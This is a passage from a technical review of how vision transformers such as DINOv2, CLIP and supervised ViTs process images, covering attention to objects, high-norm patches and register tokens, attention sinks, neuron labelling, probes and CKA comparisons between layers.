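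Identical copies of a zebra pasted onto one background had separate addresses in layer 10 of both DINOv2 and DINOv3. When the researchers moved one copy, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average in DINOv2, while the other copy's moved by only 1.0. Li and colleagues' earlier probe could no longer distinguish identical objects in late layers, but this experiment shows that at least some heads there still do.

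This is compatible with the shift from similar patches to context that Pan and colleagues found. A zebra's leg and ear can both attend to its torso without resembling it. One or two heads in a layer can also separate individuals while the others gather context, and the layer's average cosine would not reveal those heads.

### Redirecting a head to another object

To find out how patches that look different come to share an address, Sabri and colleagues averaged the keys at each place in the grid over many photographs, for the same DINOv2 head. A quadratic function of row and column captured 91% of the variation in these averages. This makes it possible for a query to select a region by position. Along one row of patches, its score for column c has the form

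score = αc + γc²

where the query determines α and γ. If γ is negative, the score peaks at column −α/(2γ). With γ = −1, an α of 8 directs attention to column 4, and an α of 20 to column 10. The offset heads that can reproduce a convolution use the same kind of formula, but their target is always at a fixed shift from the attending patch. In this head, the target depends on the object.

In two dimensions, each query has five such coefficients, which Sabri and colleagues call its spatial request. The destination calculated from the request alone explained 62% of the variation in the actual addresses. Much of the rest depends on what the keys encode about the particular photograph. This mechanism matches content with position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found that this kind of interaction was stronger in DINOv2 than in the supervised ViT.

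The researchers then tested whether the request controls attention. In each of the 215 photographs, they took a patch on person A and changed its query just enough to give it the request of a patch on person B. The patch's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22, so the head now attended more to B. Random changes of the same size to the query, which left the request unchanged, had almost no effect (−0.49). The request also explained 82% of the variation in how far the address moved.

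The same edit reversed the chosen head's preference in six of the other seven models. In the seventh, the supervised model, the difference only shrank from −0.15 to −0.06, although the edit worked on another of its heads.

Unlike the correlations and overlap scores above, the edit provides causal evidence about attention. But the researchers changed only one query in one head, and the effect on the rest of the network was small. In two later heads of DINOv2 that also distinguish individuals, attention shifted slightly towards person B but still favoured person A. So the query determines where this head attends, but changing it does not make the model treat the patch as part of person B.

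## Attention to patches that carry little image content

In the late layers of many ViTs, a few patches that show only sky, wall or lawn receive much of the attention. Walmer and colleagues found a related effect, scattered attention, in the later layers of the supervised and CLIP models they studied, where the features were still improving. These "sparse repeating patterns" appear in attention maps averaged over 5,000 photographs, for both patch and CLS tokens.

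Averaging attention maps over many photographs blurs any attention that follows the content of each one. The averages for DINO and MoCo, for example, show a blob in the centre, because photographers tend to place the main object there. Spots that remain after averaging must be in the same places in many photographs, so the content of any one photograph can explain only part of them.

### High-norm patches

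Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that many of the patches that attract this attention have unusually long vectors. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the largest DINOv2 model ("giant"), most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. High-norm patches also appeared in OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, and in DeiT III, a supervised model. The original DINO had none, so its clean attention maps are an exception.

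In DINOv2, the high-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them. OpenCLIP and DeiT III already had them at the Base size, so the training method also affects whether they appear.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these measurements on more models. They found high-norm patches even in the Small version of DeiT III, and at least as many in OpenCLIP's Base model as in its Huge one. They also found that high attention doesn't always come with a high norm, since some patches in DINOv2 Large stood out in the CLS token's attention map but had ordinary norms.

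In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) traced how high-norm patches form in a 24-layer CLIP model (layers numbered from 0). In layers 9 and 10, the patches that would later have high norms attended strongly to themselves and to the CLS token. In layers 11 to 13, these patches, usually only two or three per image, drew a large share of the attention of all tokens. When the researchers masked them, other patches developed high norms and took over their role in a roughly fixed order, so the model needs some patches of this kind but does not depend on particular ones.

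### What high-norm patches contain

Darcet and colleagues compared patches with their four neighbours just after the model turned them into tokens. The patches that later had high norms were very similar to their neighbours, so they added little information about the image. These high-norm patches were also more common near the border, which often shows background. At some grid positions, more than 20% of the tokens had a high norm, which may be why the spots in Walmer and colleagues' averages didn't blur.

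The researchers then trained linear probes on single tokens from DINOv2 giant. Some probes predicted where the token's patch was in the grid, and others predicted the category of the whole image.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position, average error in patches | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
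| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patches. A probe can thus identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from a token that started as a piece of sky, even though the token has lost much of the information about its own place and appearance. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes support the claim that these tokens store such information, but they can't show whether later layers use it.

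Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that classification is more accurate from high-norm patches than from other patches in OpenCLIP Base (69.5% versus 59.2%) and a medium-sized DeiT III (79.0% versus 69.2%). The loss of position information was less consistent across models. It was very large in DINOv2 giant, but in OpenCLIP Base the probe located high-norm patches correctly slightly more often than ordinary ones (8.2% versus 6.8%), although its average error was larger for high-norm patches.

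### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model somewhere else to store this information. They added register tokens to the input. These tokens start from learned vectors and, unlike the CLS token, are not used as output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT III with and without registers. The models trained with registers had no patch tokens with unusually high norms.

In DINOv2, both the high norms and the information moved from the patches to the registers. In a model with one register, a probe on that register recognised aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without a register. Ordinary patches were about as informative as before. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but the researchers used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

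Accuracy changed little, with DINOv2 rising from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet. DINOv2's features improved much more when used with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features, without any labels. LOST located an object correctly in 55.4% of the images in one test set, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP's features, LOST did slightly worse (37.1%, down from 38.8%). The researchers had used OpenCLIP's values for this test, and the high-norm patches that were obvious in its queries and keys hardly showed up in its values.

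Nozawa and colleagues compared the CLS token's last-layer attention in four published models, averaged over ImageNet's validation photographs. DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2 all had artefacts, meaning isolated spots of high attention, while DINOv2 with registers had clearer attention maps. But when the researchers trained a model with registers and only the second of their two extra tasks (about the outside of a box), a single patch in the top-left corner still attracted a lot of attention. This artefact was absent when they used both tasks.

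### Why a head has to attend to something

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when the image contains nothing relevant to it. For example, a head that connects faces with eyes still attends to some patches in a photograph of an empty beach, and it adds whatever it reads from them to the residual stream. It can keep this contribution small by attending mostly to a token whose value vector is close to zero. If ordinary value vectors have length 1 and one background patch has a value vector of length 0.05, a head that gives this patch 95% of its attention has an output no longer than 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

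Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found this pattern in a small supervised ViT with 12 layers. Some background patches had extreme numbers after layer 11. A head in layer 12 gave most of its attention to the same patches, whose values were smaller than those of other patches. The researchers propose the following explanation for the extreme numbers:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head gives nearly all of the token's attention to a few uninformative tokens with small values.
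2. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the scores of these tokens have to be far above the others.
3. Layer normalisation shrinks large vectors before the attention step. The previous layer's feed-forward step therefore has to write very large numbers to produce such scores.
4. Because the other weights never reach zero, training keeps pushing the scores further apart, and the numbers continue to grow.

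The last step would fit Darcet and colleagues' finding that high norms appear only after long training. *Quantizable Transformers* also tests two changes that let a head do nothing without extreme numbers. One replaces the softmax with

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

where clip sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that attends evenly to 197 tokens gives each a weight of 0.005, so its output would be zero. The other change is a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output for each token. Both made the extreme numbers much smaller.

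*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for a simple task in which a model must do nothing unless a trigger appears. To solve it almost perfectly, a one-layer softmax model has to put nearly all its attention on one fixed token whenever there is no trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, can solve the task without doing this. The fixed token in the proof is the first token of the text, which is where language models often have such an "attention sink".

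### Doing nothing and adding the same vector

The softmax explanation predicts that these tokens have value vectors near zero, so that a head can attend to them and do nothing, while the storage explanation predicts larger value vectors that pass on information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both patterns in DINOv2 giant. In the early and middle layers, heads mostly attended to tokens whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, the value vectors had ordinary lengths, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every patch.

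The researchers tested the difference by changing the values. For the first kind, setting the value to zero hardly changed the final patch features, but replacing it with the value of an ordinary patch did change them. For the second kind, setting the value to zero changed the features considerably, but replacing it with the corresponding value from another photograph had a much smaller effect. The shared vector is therefore largely the same for every image.

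This fits poorly with the idea that these heads distribute stored information about the particular photograph. It fits better with the conclusion of *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also examined ViTs and found that the few huge values in such tokens, and the registers that replace them, act as constant biases. But the probes show that a token can contain information about the image, even if a given head passes on mostly a constant.

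Fesser and colleagues also trained a ViT-L with gates. The do-nothing kind fell from 0.25 per image to none, but the kind that adds a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80. So the need to do nothing isn't the only reason attention concentrates on a few tokens.

### Adding registers without retraining

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms to a few neurons, which are the individual numbers in the wide middle part of the feed-forward step. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, high-norm patches appeared after the feed-forward step of layer 6, counting from 0, and the CLS token began to attend to them strongly just afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at these patches. DINOv2 Large showed the same sequence, starting at layer 17 of 24.

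To test whether these neurons determine where the high norms appear, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the CLS token's attention. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. The experiment is direct evidence that a patch can attract attention for reasons unrelated to what it shows.

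Moving the activations to an extra token added to the finished model, a "test-time register", removed the artefacts without any training. With DINOv2, LOST's success rate on one test set rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a model trained with registers. Classification accuracy stayed about the same.

Setting the neurons to zero was much worse, lowering OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. The model therefore depends on having high-norm tokens, but it makes little difference whether they are in the image.

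Another experiment confirmed that high-norm patches lose their local content. CLIP can misclassify an object that has the name of a different object written on it. Such writing caused misclassification in 50.5% of cases in the unmodified model, but in only 7.5% when the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing.

### Clean maps that leave out the main source

Attention maps look cleaner in models with registers, but in large models they can be misleading in another way. The maps usually leave out the registers, which have no place in the image, so they can hide much of the CLS token's attention. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied the last layer of four DINOv2 models with registers. The CLS token attended mostly to patches in the Small and Base models, but more to the registers in the Large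 and giant models. For some photographs, the CLS token in the giant model gave almost no attention to the patches.

The researchers, at the University of Tübingen, then recomputed the last attention step with the CLS token attending only to patches or only to registers. They used centred kernel alignment to compare each result with the full output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same representation of the images as the full output. This match worsened as model size increased, and in the giant model the registers alone matched the full output better than the patches did. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the patches' contribution had a cosine of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were practically unrelated.

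The registers contain information about the image. Their vectors are nearly identical for different photographs, with an average cosine of 0.9989, but only because a few huge numbers dominate the comparison. Layer normalisation scales these numbers down before the attention step, so the smaller numbers can still have an effect.

Even in models without registers, the CLS token can cause a similar problem, because the residual stream carries its earlier content past the last attention step. In the giant model, this content contributed more to the final vector than the patches did. Lappe and Giese recommend that future models have neither registers nor this shortcut for the CLS token.

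These tests cover only the last layer. Registers start out the same for every image, so any information they hold about an image must have come from its patches in earlier layers. The last layer's attention map doesn't show which patches those were.

### The effect on attention distance

A patch that attracts attention from the whole image is far from most of the patches that attend to it. It can therefore raise a head's attention distance even if the head takes almost nothing from it. If every patch gives a share s of its attention to one such storage patch, the head's attention distance is

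D = s · D_storage + (1 − s) · D_rest

where D_storage is the average distance to the storage patch and D_rest is the attention distance of the remaining weights.

In a hypothetical ViT-B/16 head, every patch gives 30% of its attention to the patches directly beside, above and below it. The table shows how the head's score depends on where the other 70% goes.

| Where the other 70% goes | Attention distance | Entropy |
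|---|---|---|
| The same adjacent patches | 16 pixels | 0.25 |
| The CLS token or a register | 16 pixels | 0.25 |
| A patch next to the centre | 65 pixels | 0.19 |
| A patch in the corner | 118 pixels | 0.19 |

The average distance to a corner patch is 161 pixels, so the last head's average attention distance is 0.7 × 161 + 0.3 × 16 = 118 pixels, about the same as for a head that attends evenly to the entire image (116 pixels). But if the corner patch has a value near zero, the head collects information only from adjacent patches. The low entropy shows that the head isn't averaging over the image, but not that most of its attention has no effect. The mutual information between attending and attended patches would also fall, from about 0.75 to 0.35, because all patches now attend to the same corner patch.

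The second row matters for comparisons between layers because attention distance leaves out the CLS token. Fesser and colleagues found that this token attracts the most attention in the early layers of DINOv2 Large, DINOv2 giant and a large OpenCLIP model. In deeper layers, patch tokens attract the most. In the invented head, moving the 70% of attention from the CLS token to a corner patch would raise the attention distance from 16 to 118 pixels, although the head would still use the same image content.

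Some of the increase in attention distance with depth may therefore come from storage patches. They can't explain all of it, since DINO has no high-norm patches and its last layers still have only global heads. The supervised and CLIP models are harder to interpret, because their patch tokens also attend to a few scattered positions in the later layers. Researchers could leave out the most attended patches and renormalise the remaining weights, as they already do with the CLS token. For the head in the last row, this would again give a distance of 16 pixels, but that distance would describe only 30% of the head's attention.

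## What the features of each layer encode

Attention maps show where a layer attends, but finding out what its features encode takes other methods. Researchers look for images that activate a neuron, train probes on a layer's output, or compare the outputs of whole layers. Most results suggest that early layers respond mainly to colours, edges and textures, and later layers to objects and their parts.

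Small receptive fields in early layers help explain why convolutional networks show the same progression, but ViTs show it without that limit. Even in MAE, where some late-layer heads remain local, the features progress towards objects, so the progression in features doesn't depend on attention going from local to global.

### Images that activate a neuron

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) provided the first visual evidence in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* by generating images that strongly activate a single neuron. Their method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the neuron's activation, summed over all patches. To get clearer images, the researchers penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels and used several shifted, recoloured and noisy copies of the image at each of 400 steps.

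This worked well for the 3,072 neurons in the wide middle part of the feed-forward step. For queries, keys and values, it produced mostly fine-grained noise that looked much the same in early and late layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that these shorter vectors have to encode more features than they have numbers, so each number responds to several unrelated things.

In ViT-B/32, the generated images showed edges and textures in early layers, then patterns and parts of objects, and finally whole objects. The researchers also found the real photographs that activated each neuron most. One neuron in layer 5 of a ViT responded to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, it was active for the image patches showing the road but not for those showing the lizard.

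Training on captions added more abstract features. A neuron in layer 10 of a CLIP model responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, which look quite different but share a theme. The researchers didn't find such neurons in models trained only to classify images.

These are selected examples, so they show that such neurons exist without showing how common they are in each layer.

### Labelling neurons with words

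Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the neurons automatically so that they could count them. They compared four ViT-B models: a supervised one, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. A neuron in their study is one of the 768 numbers that a feed-forward step outputs. The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, has three steps:

1. A CLIP model scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images.
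2. The same images go through the ViT, and the researchers record how strongly each one activates each neuron.
3. Each neuron receives the word that best fits the images that activate it most.

The score of a word c for a neuron is

score(c) = log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c)

where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The first term measures how well the word fits these images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit most images. For images that certainly belong to B, the first term is the logarithm of the product of the word's probabilities.

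Suppose that three images activate a neuron and λ is 1. "Plant" fits them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and "green" with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the products are 0.15 and 0.10. If the probability across all images is 0.20 for "plant" and 0.05 for "green", the scores are log(0.15 / 0.20) = −0.29 and log(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.69. The neuron's label is "green", although "plant" fits the three images better.

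This method labels every neuron, even one that doesn't respond to anything in particular. Dorszewski and colleagues therefore kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 per layer. They then sorted the labels into categories.

In all four models, colours were the most common category in layer 1 and had nearly disappeared by layer 12. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants had a small share at first and dominated the late layers.

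The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels each, and the late layers about twice as many. This is because many early neurons shared labels. In layer 1 of the supervised model, for example, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice.

The models also differed in some ways:

- In DINOv2, the number of different labels fell slightly in the early layers and rose sharply in the last one.
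- In MAE, almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers responded to textures and materials.
- In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled neurons in late layers responded to activities such as fishing, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

The same method gave a similar progression for a ResNet-50, with more textures in the middle layers. Fine-tuning changed the late layers to suit the new task. After fine-tuning on images of blood cells, the models had fewer distinct labels in their late layers, and a larger share of them concerned colours and textures.

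Labels of this kind are approximate. In an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, people judged that 55% to 80% of the labels fit. The method is also limited to words that CLIP can match with images, and a list of common words has few for patterns such as a line at a certain angle. Some neurons in early layers that respond to such patterns may therefore have received a colour label or none at all.

### Features labelled by people

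A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, which makes any one label misleading. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids this problem by using sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool that identified position features in ViTs. For a token's vector x in the residual stream, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and then x̂ = W_dec z + b

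where z is a longer list of feature activations, W_enc, W_dec and b are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training brings x̂ as close as possible to x. The few active features therefore have to account for most of the vector.

The researchers manually inspected 200 features in each layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, 6,600 in total. They and a separate group of 16 students who were not experts in the field also rated a random mixture of features and ordinary neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer.

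Early features often encoded lines and colours, and features for objects and other high-level concepts became more common with depth. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner was inside a single patch. A few layers later, another feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. Some responded to the space between two objects, or to vanishing points. Such features don't fit easily into a progression from textures to objects, and a method that labels features with common words would probably mislabel them.

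Early layers also encode position. Some of their features responded to a particular row, column or patch, while position features in deeper layers covered more diffuse areas. Position is a large part of the first layer's input. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, found that the position embeddings of a ViT-B/16 had about 1.2 times the magnitude of the patch vectors the model adds them to.

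*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also traces how features combine. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most influential features were the following (with layers counted from 0):

- Layers 0 to 5: the colour green
- Layer 6: round shapes
- Layer 8: round fruit
- Layer 9 onwards: Granny Smith apples

In another example, features for colour contrast contributed to a line detector, which contributed to a curve detector. Researchers had already found similar combinations in a convolutional network.

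To test whether the model uses such features, the researchers removed some that respond to misleading cues. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and a graffiti feature contributed to the model's "freight car" prediction. Across seven categories with similar problems, removing one feature per category made the model better at telling images of the real object from images with only the cue. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is causal evidence that the model uses a few late features, but most of the 6,600 features have only been described, not tested this way.

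A layer can retain information about colour even if it has few colour neurons. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) examined which images have similar representations in each layer. The early layers of all the models tested grouped images largely by low-level features such as colour and texture. DINOv2 remained sensitive to these features until its late layers, where the images closest to an outdoor photograph mostly showed green grass of similar texture. Yet Dorszewski and colleagues found hardly any colour labels in DINOv2's last layer. The colour information may be spread over many neurons that respond most strongly to something else.

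### Boundaries and depth

A probe can test for one specific property in every layer. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear probes on the patch tokens of a supervised ViT-B/16 to predict two properties:

- Boundaries: whether a patch contains part of an outline that most human annotators had drawn. The score is average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks all boundary patches above all others. Ranking the patches at random would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test images.
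- Depth: the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in the patch, in photographs of indoor scenes. The score is the average error, where 0.1 corresponds to one metre.

Sanghavi trained the same probes on a ViT with random weights as a control. Layer 0 in the table is the input to the first layer.

| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, untrained | Depth error, trained | Depth error, untrained |
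|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 | – |
| 4 | – | – | 0.0887 | 0.1112 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

Sanghavi concludes that boundaries are easiest to read at layers 5 and 6 and depth at layer 8, and describes this as a hierarchy in which local structure comes before the layout of the scene. The evidence for a gap of two or three layers is weak, because the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8. The order also disappears with larger, nonlinear probes, which did best at layers 6 and 7 for boundaries and at layer 6 for depth.

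The early layers are better evidence that boundaries come first. By layer 3, the boundary score had reached 96% of its total improvement over layer 0, while the depth error had reached only 20% of its total improvement. By layer 4, the depth error had reached 95% of its total improvement. Boundaries seem to become readable before depth, but perhaps by only one layer, and these results come from a single model.

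The control, a model with random weights, shows how much of this information comes from training. Its boundary score was about 0.60 from layer 3 onwards, well above the 0.34 of a random ranking. Training raised the score by 0.23 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 12. For depth, Sanghavi attributes much of the untrained model's performance to position. The lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces, and even an untrained ViT marks each position with its own vector. Training reduced the depth error by a further 22% at layer 8.

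Sanghavi also tested whether the model carries depth information forward or computes it again in each layer. Sanghavi took pairs of images with very different depths and replaced the part of one image's tokens that the depth probe uses with the corresponding part from the other image. After a replacement at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the probes' predictions remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After a replacement at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2.

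Sanghavi takes this fading to mean that each layer partly recomputes depth. But each layer has its own probe, and the probes may read different directions in the residual stream. In that case, the effect would fade even if the stream carried the replaced part forward unchanged. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses depth to classify images.

Probes on early layers can also succeed for superficial reasons. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether probes could separate figures from their background. On natural images, probes on early layers did better than chance, and performance peaked around the middle of the network. But the early-layer probes did not generalise to other kinds of images, where their performance fell to around chance. They had apparently learned cues that only happen to go with figures in ordinary photographs. Sanghavi's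 boundary probes were not tested this way, so similar cues could partly explain their high scores at layer 3.

### Class identity

A supervised ViT classifies an image by multiplying the final CLS vector by a matrix with one row for each category. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023), applied this matrix to every token after every layer. This is possible because the vectors have the same width throughout the network, and it requires no extra training. They scored each token by how highly it ranked the correct category:

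r = 1 − rank / number of categories

where the top category has rank 0. With 1,000 categories, a token that puts the correct one in 51st place scores 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on average.

The average score increased with depth for both the patch tokens and the CLS token in all seven models tested. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct category ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens, although only the CLS token went through the classifier during training.

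Patches that showed the object reached high scores earlier than patches of its surroundings, but in the late layers both scored highly. Vilas and colleagues then changed what the patches of ViT-B/32 could read, and measured the share of patch tokens that ranked the correct category first in the last layer:

| Change | Tokens measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention between different patches | All patches | 60.7% | 0.1% |
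| No attention from patches to the CLS token | All patches | 60.7% | Unchanged |
| Surroundings removed | Object patches | 71.9% | 44.7% |
| Object removed | Surrounding patches | 56.2% | 38.7% |

Patch tokens therefore need information from other patches, but not from the CLS token, to represent the category. The last row shows that the surroundings alone often reveal the category. Ghiasi and colleagues found something similar when they covered the main object in ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 kept 32% of its accuracy (counting an image as correct if the right category was among the top five), compared with 19% for a ResNet-50.

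Attention steps moved more tokens towards the correct category than feed-forward steps did, and started in earlier layers, but their changes were weaker. Feed-forward steps usually made their strongest changes around the second-to-last layer. In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, one feed-forward neuron promoted the categories for rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls.

An early layer with a low score may still contain information about the category, in directions that the final classifier doesn't use. Linear probes can use any direction, and they were more accurate than the final classifier in some inner layers. But the probes' scores for individual patches did not predict which patches the model's decision depended on, so a probe can find information about the category that the model doesn't use.

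The layer at which a category becomes readable also depends on model size. Krishna Kumar trained linear probes on the CLS token and found 60.4% accuracy at layer 8 of ViT-B/16, but only 28.9% at the same layer of ViT-L/16. The larger model reached a comparable stage at about layer 18 of 24. Layers of different models are therefore easier to compare by relative depth than by layer number.

Researchers disagree about what happens to the patch tokens in the last layer. Ghiasi and colleagues applied a ViT-B/16's classifier to individual patch tokens and found an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 84.2% for the CLS token. They conclude that the last layer mixes the tokens until they all contain roughly the same information. This is consistent with the low boundary score that Sanghavi reports for the last layer.

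Raghu and colleagues, however, had found that most patch tokens in the last layer resembled their own part of the image more than any other, and that probes on single patch tokens classified poorly. They used models trained on the large Google collection, and they trained their probes on only ten images per category. Either difference could have affected the results, and no experiment has settled which did.

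### How similar the layers are

Probes and labels examine one property at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), with which Raghu and colleagues found that the local heads in a ViT's first layer most resemble early ResNet features, instead compares everything in two layers at once. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of m images, containing that image's features in the first layer, and let Y be the same for the second layer. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the similarity of every pair of images according to each layer, and

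CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

To compute HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), one centres both matrices so that their rows and columns average zero, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by (m − 1)². CKA is 1 if the two layers give the same pattern of similarities. Because CKA compares only these patterns, the layers can have different numbers of neurons. Rotating a layer's features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA.

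Raghu and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair of layers in several ViTs and ResNets. In the ResNets, the lower layers resembled one another and so did the higher layers, but the two groups were much less alike. In the ViTs, even low and high layers were quite similar.

They also found that the lower half of the ResNet was similar to about the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half was similar to about the next third. The ViT's remaining layers were less like any part of the ResNet.

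Early and late layers can be highly similar even though their features progress from colours to objects. The shortcuts carry features forward, so a late layer can still contain most of what an early layer encoded, along with new features. In the Granny Smith example, the feature for green stayed active through six layers. Also, the labels that Dorszewski and colleagues counted describe the output of each feed-forward step, which is only part of what the residual stream contains.

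CKA can also miss a new feature if its variance is small. Suppose the images are a red car, a red dog, a blue car and a blue dog. An early layer has one feature, for colour. A late layer keeps that feature and adds a weaker one for category.

| Image | Early layer: colour | Late layer: colour | Late layer: category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red dog | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue car | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
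| Blue dog | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The sum of products is 16 for K with itself, 16 for K with L, and 17 for L with itself. The CKA is therefore 16 / √(16 × 17) = 0.97, so the layers look almost identical. But a probe could separate the cars from the dogs perfectly in the late layer and not at all in the early one.

This happens because strong features dominate the measure. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance. In the example, the category feature has a quarter of the colour feature's variance, so it adds a sixteenth as much to the sum for the late layer.

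The effect can be large in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removed components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of the lowest variance. CKA did not detectably change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found more structure in ViTs than the earlier picture of uniform layers suggests. In the many ViTs it compared, the layers formed a few consecutive groups, with high similarity inside each group. A single layer, applied repeatedly, could approximate a whole group.

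## Whether attention maps show what a layer uses

A late-layer attention map that covers the dog in a photograph may not show why the model answered "dog". Reading the map that way assumes that the patches with the highest weights contribute most to the layer's output, and that these contributions determine the prediction. There are three reasons to doubt this: attention weights don't reflect the size of the values they multiply, the residual stream carries information that bypasses attention, and later layers mix tokens that earlier layers have already mixed.

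### Large weights on small values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Token j contributes the product αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), so the length of its contribution depends on both factors. An attention map shows only the first.

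Suppose that the CLS token attends to two patches, one showing sky and the other a bird's beak.

| Patch | Weight α | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| Beak | 0.2 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |

The sky patch receives four times as much attention as the beak, but the beak contributes two and a half times as much to the output.

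Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the transformed values in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The token that separates paragraphs received very high weights but contributed little. Its transformed values tended to be shorter when its weights were higher (rank correlation −0.69), so the two factors largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words received about as much attention as rare words but had shorter transformed values. BERT's attention maps are therefore most misleading for separators and punctuation, and they also overstate the contribution of common words.

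The closest equivalents in a ViT are the background patches with very small values that Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2. The length of a contribution is a better guide than the attention weight alone, but still incomplete, because two long contributions in opposite directions cancel out.

### The residual stream and mixed tokens

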